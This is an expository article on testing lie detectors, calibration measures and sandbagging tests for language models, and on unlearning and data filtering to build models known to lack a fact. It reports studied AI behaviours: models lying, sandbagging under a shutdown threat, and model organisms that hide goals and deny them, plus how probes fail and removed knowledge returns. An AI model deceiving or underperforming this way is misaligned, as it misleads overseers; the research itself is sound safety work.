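# Removing knowledge from language models to test lie detectors, calibration and sandbagging detection

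## Why testing an honesty detector requires knowing what the model knows

Some of what large language models assert is false. Researchers have built tools to find out what lies behind such assertions, including lie detectors, measures of confidence, and tests for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Checking whether one of these tools works requires test cases with a *ground truth*, a correct label that does not come from the tool itself. For honesty, that label depends on whether the model knew the answer, and a wrong answer alone does not show this. One proposal is to delete a body of knowledge from a trained model, or train a model without it, and use the result as a labelled case of a model that does not know.

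*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) includes a multiple-choice question about the quick way to crack passwords. The model picks "brute force attack", but the answer key lists "rainbow table". The model may have the fact wrong, or it may have no view and have guessed. It may know the right answer and assert something else, which is a lie. Or it may be *sandbagging*, which means performing below its true ability on an evaluation while keeping that ability. All four explanations fit this transcript on its own. But the user had just mentioned wanting to get into a boss's email without permission, and under a different prompt without that remark the model chose "rainbow table", so Hopkins and colleagues count the wrong answer as a lie.

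The possibilities form a small table, with what the model said in the columns and what it knows in the rows. We can directly observe only what it said.

| | True answer | False answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Honest | Lie or sandbagging if deliberate, otherwise a slip | False denial: a lie if deliberate, otherwise excess caution |
| Does not know the answer | Lucky guess, honest if the model presents it as a guess | Error or guess: wrong, but not a lie | Honest |

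Everyone agrees that a reply is honest in two of these cells, the top left, where the model knows the answer and gives it, and the bottom right, where it doesn't know and says so. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as a formula. Let *k* be 1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it does not, and let *c* be 1 for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". A reply is honest exactly when *k* × *c* = 1. *BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark, adds up the same two cells to compute its self-knowledge rate.

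The dispute is over the bottom middle cell. Under the formula, a false answer always scores zero, so an innocent mistake earns no more credit than a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two by defining lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. They record cases where the model has no consistent belief separately and never count them as lying. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) takes an intermediate position with "epistemic honesty", the disposition to assert things in proportion to one's justification for them. By this standard, a model can occasionally be wrong and still be honest, but a confident invention is a failure even if it happens to be true. A definition like Ren and colleagues' is the useful one for testing a lie detector, and from here on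 a *lie* is a false statement by a model that believes it to be false.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what a model knows, so they approximate it by accuracy. They sample several answers to each question and treat it as known if the share of correct answers passes a threshold. This is reasonable when the model is trying, but if a model hides an answer every time, the question is classed as unknown and the model's false denials count as honest. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, is stricter and counts a question as known only if the model answers correctly under every rotation of the answer options. A model that guessed at random among four options on each rotation would pass about once in 256 questions, and one that always picked the first option would never pass. This removes most lucky guesses from the questions counted as known, but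 it still requires some condition in which the model does its best.

### Lie detectors, calibration measures and sandbagging tests

Some lie detectors use only text. A second language model judges the transcript, or the tester asks follow-up questions and looks for a pattern in the replies. Others use a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, build a probe from role-play. They average the activations while a model plays deceptive characters, subtract the average while it plays honest ones, and call the difference *d*. For a new reply, they average the activations over its words to get a vector *z* and compute the score ⟨*z*, *d*/‖*d*‖⟩. This score measures how far *z* extends in the direction of *d*, and a high score suggests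 a lie.

Papers in this area often use two measures of success. *AUROC* is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case (here a lie) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Hopkins and colleagues prefer it to plain accuracy because it does not depend on the threshold for flagging a reply. *Balanced accuracy*, which does depend on the threshold, is the mean of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest replies that it passes. A detector that never flags anything gets 0.5, however rare lies are. A detector can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In one dataset that Al Zami and colleagues study, a probe at a model's middle layer ranks lies well but catches none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. At an earlier layer, the same kind of probe has an AUROC of 0.12, so it scores the honest reply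 above the lie in roughly 88% of pairs.

That dataset shows why the knowledge label matters. It is part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, and contains hazardous questions that a model denies being able to answer. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge. A crude rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues then keep only the 190 replies that consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 are lies because the model knew the answer, and 112 are honest because it didn't. On this subset, every role-play direction they tried at Llama's middle layer did no better than random directions can. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar confusion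 elsewhere: many existing probes track whether the model is following instructions, or how likely its wording is, because those features correlated with truth in the training data.

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence, stated or computed, and how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence, about seventy should be correct, and on a four-option question it knows nothing about, its confidence should be near 25%. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reduces the many definitions of honesty to self-knowledge and self-expression, and calibration bears on both. Testing calibration at the limits of a model's knowledge requires questions the model cannot answer. A common source is questions that nobody can answer, such as the *BeHonest* item asking whether we are alone in the universe. But such questions look different from ordinary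 ones. Al Zami and colleagues used 60 easy questions and 60 unanswerable ones, all written by the AI assistant Claude Opus, and a text classifier told the two groups apart with 95% accuracy. On a second set, with matched pairs, its accuracy was still 86%. A model could therefore score well on such a test by recognising the style of unanswerable questions, even if it could not tell what it knows.

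Sandbagging tests address evaluations in which a model has a reason to do badly. In one example from Hopkins and colleagues, a model is given a chess puzzle and a system prompt that threatens permanent shutdown if its rating rises above 1200. The model passes over the winning queen move, which it finds when the prompt merely describes it as a strong player. Sandbagging is most worrying in tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer may release a model based on a low score. Dingeto points out that a model that hides an answer and a model that never had it can give the same wrong output. A sandbagging detector therefore needs examples of real inability for comparison, and these are hard to find because any model that fails a test might be sandbagging.

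### How test cases get their labels

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a lie when the researchers had told the model to deceive and the model gets the same statement right under other conditions. Many lie-detection datasets rely on some version of this rule. Instead of instructing the model to deceive, Ren and colleagues pressure it with a situation that rewards a false statement. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. A judge model translates each reply into a position on the fact, and the researchers compare the positions. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated pipeline 86.4% of the time.

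Both methods measure a model's belief in one conversation and assume that the model also holds it in another. Hopkins and colleagues adopt an argument from earlier work that this assumption can fail, as do Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute.

A model's false statement may be a reflex. A stick insect gives observers a false belief without planning to, and a model may likewise produce a falsehood because some cue in the prompt triggers it. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* gives the example of a model whose training makes it always say that the sky is green, and this model is not deceiving anyone. If researchers label that output a lie and a probe does not flag it, they will record a miss even though the probe may have been right.

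Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. Ren and colleagues' scenarios include a media officer at a drug company whose manager wants the public to hear about a packaging defect and not about contamination. A model that blames the packaging may be lying, or it may be writing a character's lines. Hopkins and colleagues use such scenarios but say their labels for them are less certain.

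The prompt may also change the belief itself. If a model is told that it is someone else and then answers every question consistently from that standpoint, it may no longer have its old belief to contradict. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a model that illustrates the problem. When the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. When the prompt identifies the user as a free customer, the model behaves as it did before the extra training, and it also denies having the hidden goal. The enterprise denial is a lie by design, but Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona in some sense believes it has no such goal.

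All this depends on what it means for a machine to believe something. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* distinguishes the algorithm a model runs from the beliefs and aims that people attribute to it to predict its behaviour. Sometimes a single internal variable may correspond to a belief, in which case a probe can find it. But a chess program that searches through possible moves can "know" that one move is better than another without storing that fact in any one component. Deception might be spread across components in the same way.

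The published reply to these difficulties accepts most of them and narrows the target. A detector need not establish that a model is scheming. It is enough to find statements that the model believes to be false, and for many plain facts one can measure whether a model believes them, by asking in different ways and checking that the answers hang together. Hollinsworth and colleagues adopt this target under the name "knowing falsehoods" and accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

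- the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool;
- the model asserts it once the researcher takes out the pressure to say otherwise;
- the model did well on training data that it could not have predicted without taking the fact in.

This makes labelling easier. In their dataset of 163,016 transcripts, which uses mainly the first ground, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, taking another model's verdicts as the reference. But when the contradicting evidence is in the conversation, anyone who reads the conversation can spot the falsehood. The cases that need a detector of hidden belief depend on the other two grounds, and the low error rate does not apply to those.

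The labelling behind the password example shows how high the error can run. Hopkins and colleagues, working with Anthropic, collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in twelve settings. They asked each question neutrally, then again under pressure. They treated conflicting answers as a candidate lie and asked a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" to see whether the model would stand by it. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about the task, which changed about a quarter of the labels.

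Most of the changes were in settings where random variation could look like dishonesty. In the sycophancy setting, a user states a wrong opinion and the researchers look for models that switch to it. But adding a hint to a prompt makes some answers flip in both directions, and the original labels counted every flip toward the user's view as sycophancy. In a variant that compares how a model judges a message with how it judges the same message under its own name, 46% of the labels were unstable on review. GPT-5, which served as the judge, isn't a firm standard either. It agreed with a human annotator on every sycophancy case and 90% of the sandbagging cases, but on only 60% of the cases from games. Each category had about ten cases, so one disagreement changes a figure by about ten points. The researchers write that they "find it difficult to trust even our best labels".

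Some labels are wrong simply because the answer key is wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked WMDP, a question set on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that several lie-detection datasets reuse. Their checker, a model without the usual training to refuse, flagged 20% of the questions as having an incorrect key and a further 10% as having several right answers or none. In a Liars' Bench dataset built on WMDP, the checker disagreed with the key for 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. This gap is to be expected, because a model that switches to the right answer when the key is wrong appears to be lying. The checker also makes mistakes, though Cooney and colleagues' spot checks by hand found a comparably high error rate.

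### Why proving a hidden belief is itself lie detection

Better labelling would help with much of this, but it would not remove a problem that Cooney and colleagues identify. They picture the evaluation as a game in which a red team builds examples of lying models and a blue team tries to catch them. The red team has to show that its models really lie, which by definition means showing that they believe the opposite of what they say. But any method that can show this is itself a lie detector. So the red team can submit only lies that some detection method has already exposed in some setting, and the hardest lies never enter the test. Moreover, if several methods all reveal a model's belief, that belief may be easy to read in general, and a new detector's success on that model would then be weak evidence that it works on harder ones.

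How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many in an audit, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%". To test the weak hope, it may be enough to show that the detector helps catch a model that misbehaves, but testing the strong hope requires verifying what the model believes.

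Their solution was to train thirteen *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a trait so that researchers can study how to detect it. These models reason about a hidden belief in their chain of thought (the working text a model writes before its answer), then deny it in the answer. Researchers can verify the belief by reading the chain of thought, but any detector that also reads it gains an advantage, and the detector that did so performed much better than the others.

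Hollinsworth and colleagues later ran their probes on some of these organisms and found that they failed on one, a model that deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong when they are in English. The AUROC was 0.63. After investigating further, including with a second kind of tool for reading activations, they concluded that the probe was working and that the model did not necessarily believe, in that context, that it had the goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Their conclusion may well be right. But if a miss can count as evidence that the belief was absent, the test can no longer show that the probe fails. Settling whether it failed would require a label of what the model believed from an independent source.

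Existing organisms rarely come with such a label. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of organisms with publicly available weights and found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The builders of three families checked only behaviour. These families are the password-locked models, which underperform unless a trigger string is present; a set of sandbagging models built for an auditing game; and AuditBench, a collection of models with fourteen hidden behaviours. The builders of the sandbagging set wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

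For three more families of models, there is an argument that the model holds the relevant belief, but the argument does not rule out a learned reflex. Models in the first family keep a secret word and give hints about it, those in the second follow an encoded instruction while denying that they can decode it, and those in the third answer wrongly when the prompt contains a certain type of phrase. In each case, the builders kept the crucial item out of the training data, so the model cannot have memorised it. However, it could still have learned a pattern linking inputs to outputs without representing the secret internally.

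The strongest of the seven is Gender Secret, a family of models that treat the user as one particular gender and deny knowing it. Its builders tested the models on new prompts where gender matters only implicitly. Cooney and colleagues wrote more prompts of this type, such as a translation into French where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. On these, an earlier model trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own versions assumed the intended gender 60% of the time on one base model and 78% on another.

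Asking the models does not solve this problem. Llama-3.3-70B, the base model for many of these organisms, said it had four AuditBench traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, even though it was never trained to have them.

Cooney and colleagues sort the evidence that a model believes something into three kinds, and they do not claim that any of them is enough alone. *Behavioural* evidence is what the model says or does, in its chain of thought or in other contexts. It has to show that the model holds the belief when it lies, and the questioning must not plant that belief. Starting the model's reply with part of the answer, for example, may create the belief being tested. *Internal* evidence comes from the model's activations, and in practice it has been hard to make reliable and general. *Instillation* evidence is about how the model acquired the belief, through documents in the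 prompt or through training. For example, a model presumably retains widely known facts from its original training, but this assumption is weaker for implausible claims, which a model may repeat without believing.

### Taking the label from the model's history

Knowledge removal supports the claim that a model does not know something, just as instillation supports the claim that a model believes something its training put there. Developers can take knowledge out by *unlearning* (changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge) or keep it out by *data filtering* (removing documents on a topic before training). Either method produces a *deprived model*, while an *intact model* has the knowledge in question. *Twin models* are an intact and a deprived model that are otherwise as alike as possible.

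Suppose that both twins get the same question on the removed topic and both reply "I do not know the answer." The question and the reply match exactly. Liars' Bench also has identical denials, but its lies and honest replies answer different questions. The label for the deprived twin comes from its training record, so nobody has to infer its beliefs from its replies or activations, and this half of the test is not circular.

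Removing knowledge from a model helps test an honesty detector only if the removal worked. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to say "I don't know" about a topic. They refuse at a high rate but keep substantial knowledge of the topic, which the paper calls "masked knowledge". A researcher who believed such a model was ignorant would label its false denials as honest. If the researcher checks the removal only by asking the model questions, the label still depends on the model's willingness to answer.

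If the removal works, it produces models known to lack the knowledge, which the bottom row of the table is missing. When a lie detector flags such a model's "I don't know" as false, or a sandbagging test reports that the model is concealing the answer, the tester can count the result as a false alarm. If the model states 90% confidence in an answer on the removed topic, hidden knowledge can't justify that confidence.

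The method does not prove that a model is lying. An intact twin that denies knowing the answer does have the knowledge, but its denial may still be an automatic response learned in safety training or part of a role it is playing. Showing that it believed otherwise when it replied requires the same disputed evidence as before. A model whose knowledge has been removed is not necessarily honest either, because it can bluff. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a bluff about a fact on which the model has no belief is not a lie, though few people would call it candid.

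## Removing knowledge from a trained model

The surest way to remove knowledge from a language model is to train a new model from scratch on the same data without the relevant documents. *Exact unlearning* means obtaining the parameters that this retraining would produce. Retraining a large model for every deletion is too expensive, so almost all methods aim at *approximate unlearning*, a cheaper edit that only has to make the model's outputs statistically similar to those of the retrained one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) traces both ideas to research on privacy and the "right to be forgotten".

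The *forget set* is the material a developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the material on which the model should stay the same. *KUDA* (2026) formally defines the target of approximate unlearning. For every question *x* and answer *y* in the original training data, the edited model should give *y* about the same probability as a model trained only on the retain set. The paper calls this retain-only model the "golden baseline".

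The golden baseline is a deprived model by construction. An approximately unlearned model counts as deprived only if its internals and outputs both resemble the baseline's, but the definition of approximate unlearning covers only outputs.

### A measurable standard: the invented authors of TOFU

Nobody outside the large developers can retrain a commercial-scale model to get the golden baseline. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by using made-up knowledge. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned two small models on them. Because these authors exist nowhere else, the models could have learned about them only during this short fine-tuning. A comparison model not trained on some of the authors, which the paper calls the retain model, therefore takes just one more fine-tuning run from the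 same starting point. Apart from what it didn't learn about the omitted authors, the retain model differs little from the model trained on all 200.

Invented facts can be guessable. In a first batch of 50 invented authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s, very often 1975, and often used "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in their book titles. A model could have learned these patterns elsewhere and answered correctly without having seen the profiles. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance and drew title words from a list of real books.

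The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. To check whether a model has forgotten them, Maini and colleagues compute a *truth ratio* for each question:

truth ratio = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer, reworded)

The ratio divides the probability a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded version of the right answer, with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. For example, one question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. A model that has learned about Montenegro gives the wrong answers a lower probability than the right one, so its ratio is low. The right answer is reworded because a model may no longer produce the exact sentence it was trained on but still give the fact a higher probability than the wrong answers.

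They then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retain model, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A small *p*-value means that the two sets of ratios differ detectably, so the unlearning has failed. A large *p*-value is weaker evidence that it succeeded, since a test may miss a real difference, especially with only 40 questions about two authors. Even on those 40 questions, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a *p*-value of 0.05. On larger forget sets, some runs scored well on forgetting, but the models had become useless for other purposes. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning.

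### Lowering the probability of the answer

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on a loss with two parts, which *Unlearners Can Lie* gives in general form:

total loss = forget term + λ × retain term

The forget term is an average over the forget set and falls as the model loses the unwanted knowledge. The retain term is an average over the retain set and rises if the model gets worse on that set. The weight λ sets how much the retain term counts. The retain term is usually the ordinary prediction loss or a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. The methods differ mainly in the forget term. To compare them, suppose a model has learned about all 200 authors and Montenegro is in the forget set.

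*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the text in the data instead of raising it. With each step, "historical fiction" becomes a less likely reply to the question about Montenegro. The procedure has no natural end, because a probability can always get closer to zero. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyse a simple classifier and find that the updates stay about as large after it has stopped predicting the answer. On TOFU, the model's general usefulness soon drops to zero, which they call "catastrophic collapse". Gradient difference, a variant that adds a retain term, does less damage.

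*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) makes the push fade. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and keeps only the rejected half. The forget term is

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + *r*ᵝ), where *r* = π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)

Here *x* is a question from the forget set and *y* is its original answer. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives it. Their ratio *r* starts at 1 and falls as training proceeds. The positive number β controls how soon the push fades, and the average runs over the forget set.

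Differentiating this loss gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2*r*ᵝ/(1 + *r*ᵝ). The multiplier starts at 1, so the two methods take the same first step. With β = 1, once the probability of "historical fiction" has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the multiplier is about 0.02 and training on that question has little further effect. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues report that NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results in forgetting half or more of the TOFU data.

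Both losses depend only on how probable certain words are. Training can lower that probability by erasing the link between Montenegro and her genre, or by disturbing the steps that look the link up. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) investigates which happens. It starts from a common account of how a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, stores facts. In each layer, a block called the MLP holds a set of *value vectors*, which carry the content. For each input, the MLP computes a coefficient for each value vector and outputs the sum of the vectors weighted by these coefficients. Attention, the other main component of a layer, moves information between words.

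Hong and colleagues unlearned ten well-known concepts from each of two 7-billion-parameter models, using gradient difference and direct preference optimization, the method from which NPO derives. They then restored parts of the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the original output returned, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Restoring the value vectors recovered less than 0.001 in any set of layers. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers recovered 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together raised the peak above 0.9.

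So the methods had left the stored content almost unchanged and altered how the model retrieves it. The restored coefficients come from a model that can give the answer, so they may supply part of it. But the recovered output still passes through the unlearned model's own value vectors, so those vectors must still work. Hong and colleagues did not run this experiment on NPO. Since NPO acts on the same probabilities, the model probably still stores Montenegro's genre but no longer retrieves it by the usual route.

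### Scrambling or rerouting the activations

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) acts on the model's activations partway through the computation. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

RMU loss = average over forget texts of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c* *u*‖² + α × average over retain texts of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

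In this formula, *x* is a text, and *h*(*x*) is the activation vector at one chosen layer of the model in training, averaged over the words of the text. *h*₀(*x*) is the same vector in the frozen original model. The vector *u* has length 1 and a random direction, which the researcher draws once and then keeps. The number *c* sets the length of the target vector, and α is the weight on the retain term, like λ in the general formula. The double bars denote the length of a vector. The first half of the loss moves the activations for every forget text toward the same meaningless target, and the second half keeps the activations for retain texts close to their original values.

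When this model processes the question about Montenegro, its activations at the chosen layer land near *c* *u*, as they would for a question about any other forgotten author. The later layers then receive almost no information that distinguishes one question from another. Dang and colleagues derive from this that the next-word scores become more random and the model less confident, so it gives a wrong or nonsensical answer. They also find that RMU works poorly at middle and late layers, where the activations' length can exceed *c*, and correct this by scaling *c* to that length.

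*The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced both RMU and the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. One version of that paper describes a similar method called CUT, which replaces RMU's random direction with the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it. On a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations at every layer to pick the right option. Because the probes did only slightly better than guessing, Li and colleagues conclude that CUT does more than hide the knowledge.

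That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A failed linear probe shows that the answer can't be read linearly from the activations, but scrambling the model's computation would also make the probe fail, even if the weights still held the fact. CUT updates the weights of only three neighbouring layers, so anything the other layers store about the topic remains.

*Circuit breaking* also works on activations, but it has no fixed target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use the forget term

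circuit-breaking loss = max(0, cos(*h*(*x*), *h*₀(*x*)))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the new activation vector and the original one. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles, and the model may settle on any direction that satisfies this. There is no *c* to tune. The retain term is the distance between new and original activations on ordinary text. Training begins with all the weight on the forget term and ends with equal weight on both.

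Zou and colleagues built the method to stop harmful replies, and their forget texts are harmful replies with the user's request removed. The Montenegro equivalent would be sentences about her books. When the model starts to write one, its activations move away from those that used to complete it, and the sentence becomes incoherent. In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate of attacks that try to elicit harmful text fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss in conversational quality. These rates measure what an attacker can get the model to write, not what the model stores. The training freezes all the original weights and adds small matrices beside them, known as LoRA adapters, so anyone who removes the adapters recovers the original model.

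### Training the model to say "I don't know"

The simplest approach is to keep the forget-set questions and replace their answers. Maini and colleagues pair each question with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants, and minimise

refusal loss = prediction loss on the retain set + prediction loss on the forget questions with their new answers

The model learns to deny knowing Montenegro's genre, but nothing in the loss makes "historical fiction" less likely relative to "romance". The truth ratio can expose this because it compares right and wrong answers, whatever the model would have said unprompted. In preliminary experiments, *Unlearners Can Lie* found that such training mostly teaches the model to answer certain phrasings with "I don't know", and rewording the question often breaks the denial. The paper's own method, ReVa, starts from a model that has already gone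 through RMU and aligns its activations with a direction associated with refusal. A ReVa model should therefore admit it doesn't know something it can no longer retrieve, whereas a plain RMU model would tend to make something up.

### Which of these models can be called ignorant

A refusal-trained model cannot be called ignorant, because only the wording of its answers has changed.

Models with blocked access are harder to classify, and the right label depends on the detector. If the model's lookup fails on every version of the question, the model plausibly has no belief for its reply to contradict, and "I don't know" is honest even though the fact is still in the weights. A probe that reads layers before the block might still indicate a belief. If a little training would bring the answers back, testers shouldn't count a sandbagging test's report of retained ability as an error, because the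 report is true. The label "ignorant" is safe for every kind of detector only when the fact has been removed from the weights.

It is still disputed whether current methods ever eliminate knowledge from a model or only suppress its expression. A July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, lists the question as unresolved.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues tested approximate unlearning in its ideal form. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the *oracle*, on the English text only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until it behaved almost identically to the oracle. By the output-based definition, this is close to perfect unlearning of Korean. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster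 than the oracle. They got the same result with models trained to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

This is a problem for any standard based only on outputs, including the *KUDA* definition and the TOFU test, because a model can match the golden baseline on every answer and still contain the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues found a possible remedy in the same experiment. They also trained a third model to imitate the oracle, this time starting from random weights, and it relearned about as slowly as the oracle itself. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called *distillation*. A student that starts from random weights has no old knowledge and can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so it learns little Korean from a teacher that never displays its own.

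In practice there is no oracle to copy, so the teacher has to be an ordinary unlearned model. Lee and colleagues made teachers with gradient difference, with RMU and with a method that pushes predictions on the forget set toward a uniform distribution, then distilled each into a randomly initialized student of the same size. The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. The student was less resistant when its teacher had unlearned less cleanly, as with RMU on the arithmetic task, where the teacher still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right and only 62% of the permitted ones.

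Distilling from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

and then distils from the undamaged teacher. (α and β are new quantities here.) At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself, and at α = β = 1 it is a fresh network. The larger α is, the more robust the removal and the longer the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the compute.

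These results come mostly from models of about 100 million parameters, with very clean splits between wanted and unwanted material. On Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions, UNDO still slowed relearning, but the MMLU score dropped by about 4.9 points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the weaker result came from too little repair, because they distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original training corpus.

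A distilled student is more likely than any other model in this section to lack the removed knowledge, which makes it useful for an honesty test. But it is less closely matched to the intact model. Because it was trained from different random weights, its activations may be arranged differently, so a probe fitted to the intact model may not work on it. To get a matched pair, a tester would probably have to distil the intact model too, from the same starting weights as the student.

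### Claims of deeper removal in 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why edits come undone so easily. They sort the directions in a model's activation space by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and standard unlearning mainly moves activations along those. Later fine-tuning mainly moves them back. Under a simplified linear analysis, the share of the change that *T* steps of fine-tuning reverse along a direction is about

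1 − exp(−*k*σ²*T*)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and *k* is a positive constant. High-variance directions recover within a few steps and low-variance ones hardly at all. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that the edit falls on the rest.

They evaluate it with a *relearning test*, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on 80% of the removed questions and check whether accuracy recovers on the other 20%. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 57.6% before any unlearning. "MLP Breaking" is a loss similar to circuit breaking, applied to MLP outputs. "CIR" is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the training updates.

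| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The last row is a large improvement, and the MMLU score fell by less than half a point. However, most of the improvement comes from the older technique, and the new one alone helps RMU very little. Xiao and colleagues also had no copy of Llama that had never learned the material, so we don't know how far 31.6% is from the score such a model would get after the same training.

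TOFU does provide such a copy. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses it to test a method called DareU, by fine-tuning unlearned models on the forgotten authors and tracking how quickly the answers return. DareU resists relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training, but not as well as the retrained model.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "depth" in a different sense, to mean that the model can no longer infer the removed fact from other facts. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The paper's method, DUMIC, searches the model for chains of facts that support the target. It then picks a set of facts whose removal breaks every chain it found, giving priority to facts the model holds with less confidence, and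 unlearns them along with the target using a standard method such as NPO.

They tested DUMIC on 100 Harry Potter facts per model and scored how far the supporting chains had weakened. A score of 0 means no change, 1 means every chain is broken, and a negative score means the model has become more confident in the chains. With NPO on Qwen3.5-27B, removing only the targets scored 0.794 and DUMIC scored 0.926. But DUMIC did more damage to neighbouring facts, and the share on which the model kept its original answer fell from 0.889 to 0.777. Removing every supporting fact they found did even more damage, and on Gemma4-31B it reduced both that share and the model's reasoning score to zero.

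The comparison favours DUMIC somewhat, because the score measures damage to supporting facts and DUMIC is trained to damage them. Supporting facts still matter for labels, because a model that can infer an answer from them is not ignorant of it. Wang and colleagues measure answers and confidence, and their main experiments include no relearning test. Their results show that the model has fewer ways to reach the fact, but not whether the fact is still in the weights.

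## Training a model that never learned the knowledge

An unlearned model may still hold the removed fact in its weights, and this is hard to check. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the fact out of the training data. To make twins this way, the developer trains two models with the same architecture, settings and amount of text, but removes the documents on one topic from one model's training data. Maini and colleagues' TOFU models are twins of this kind, but they differ only in a short fine-tuning run. Later experiments withhold the knowledge from *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

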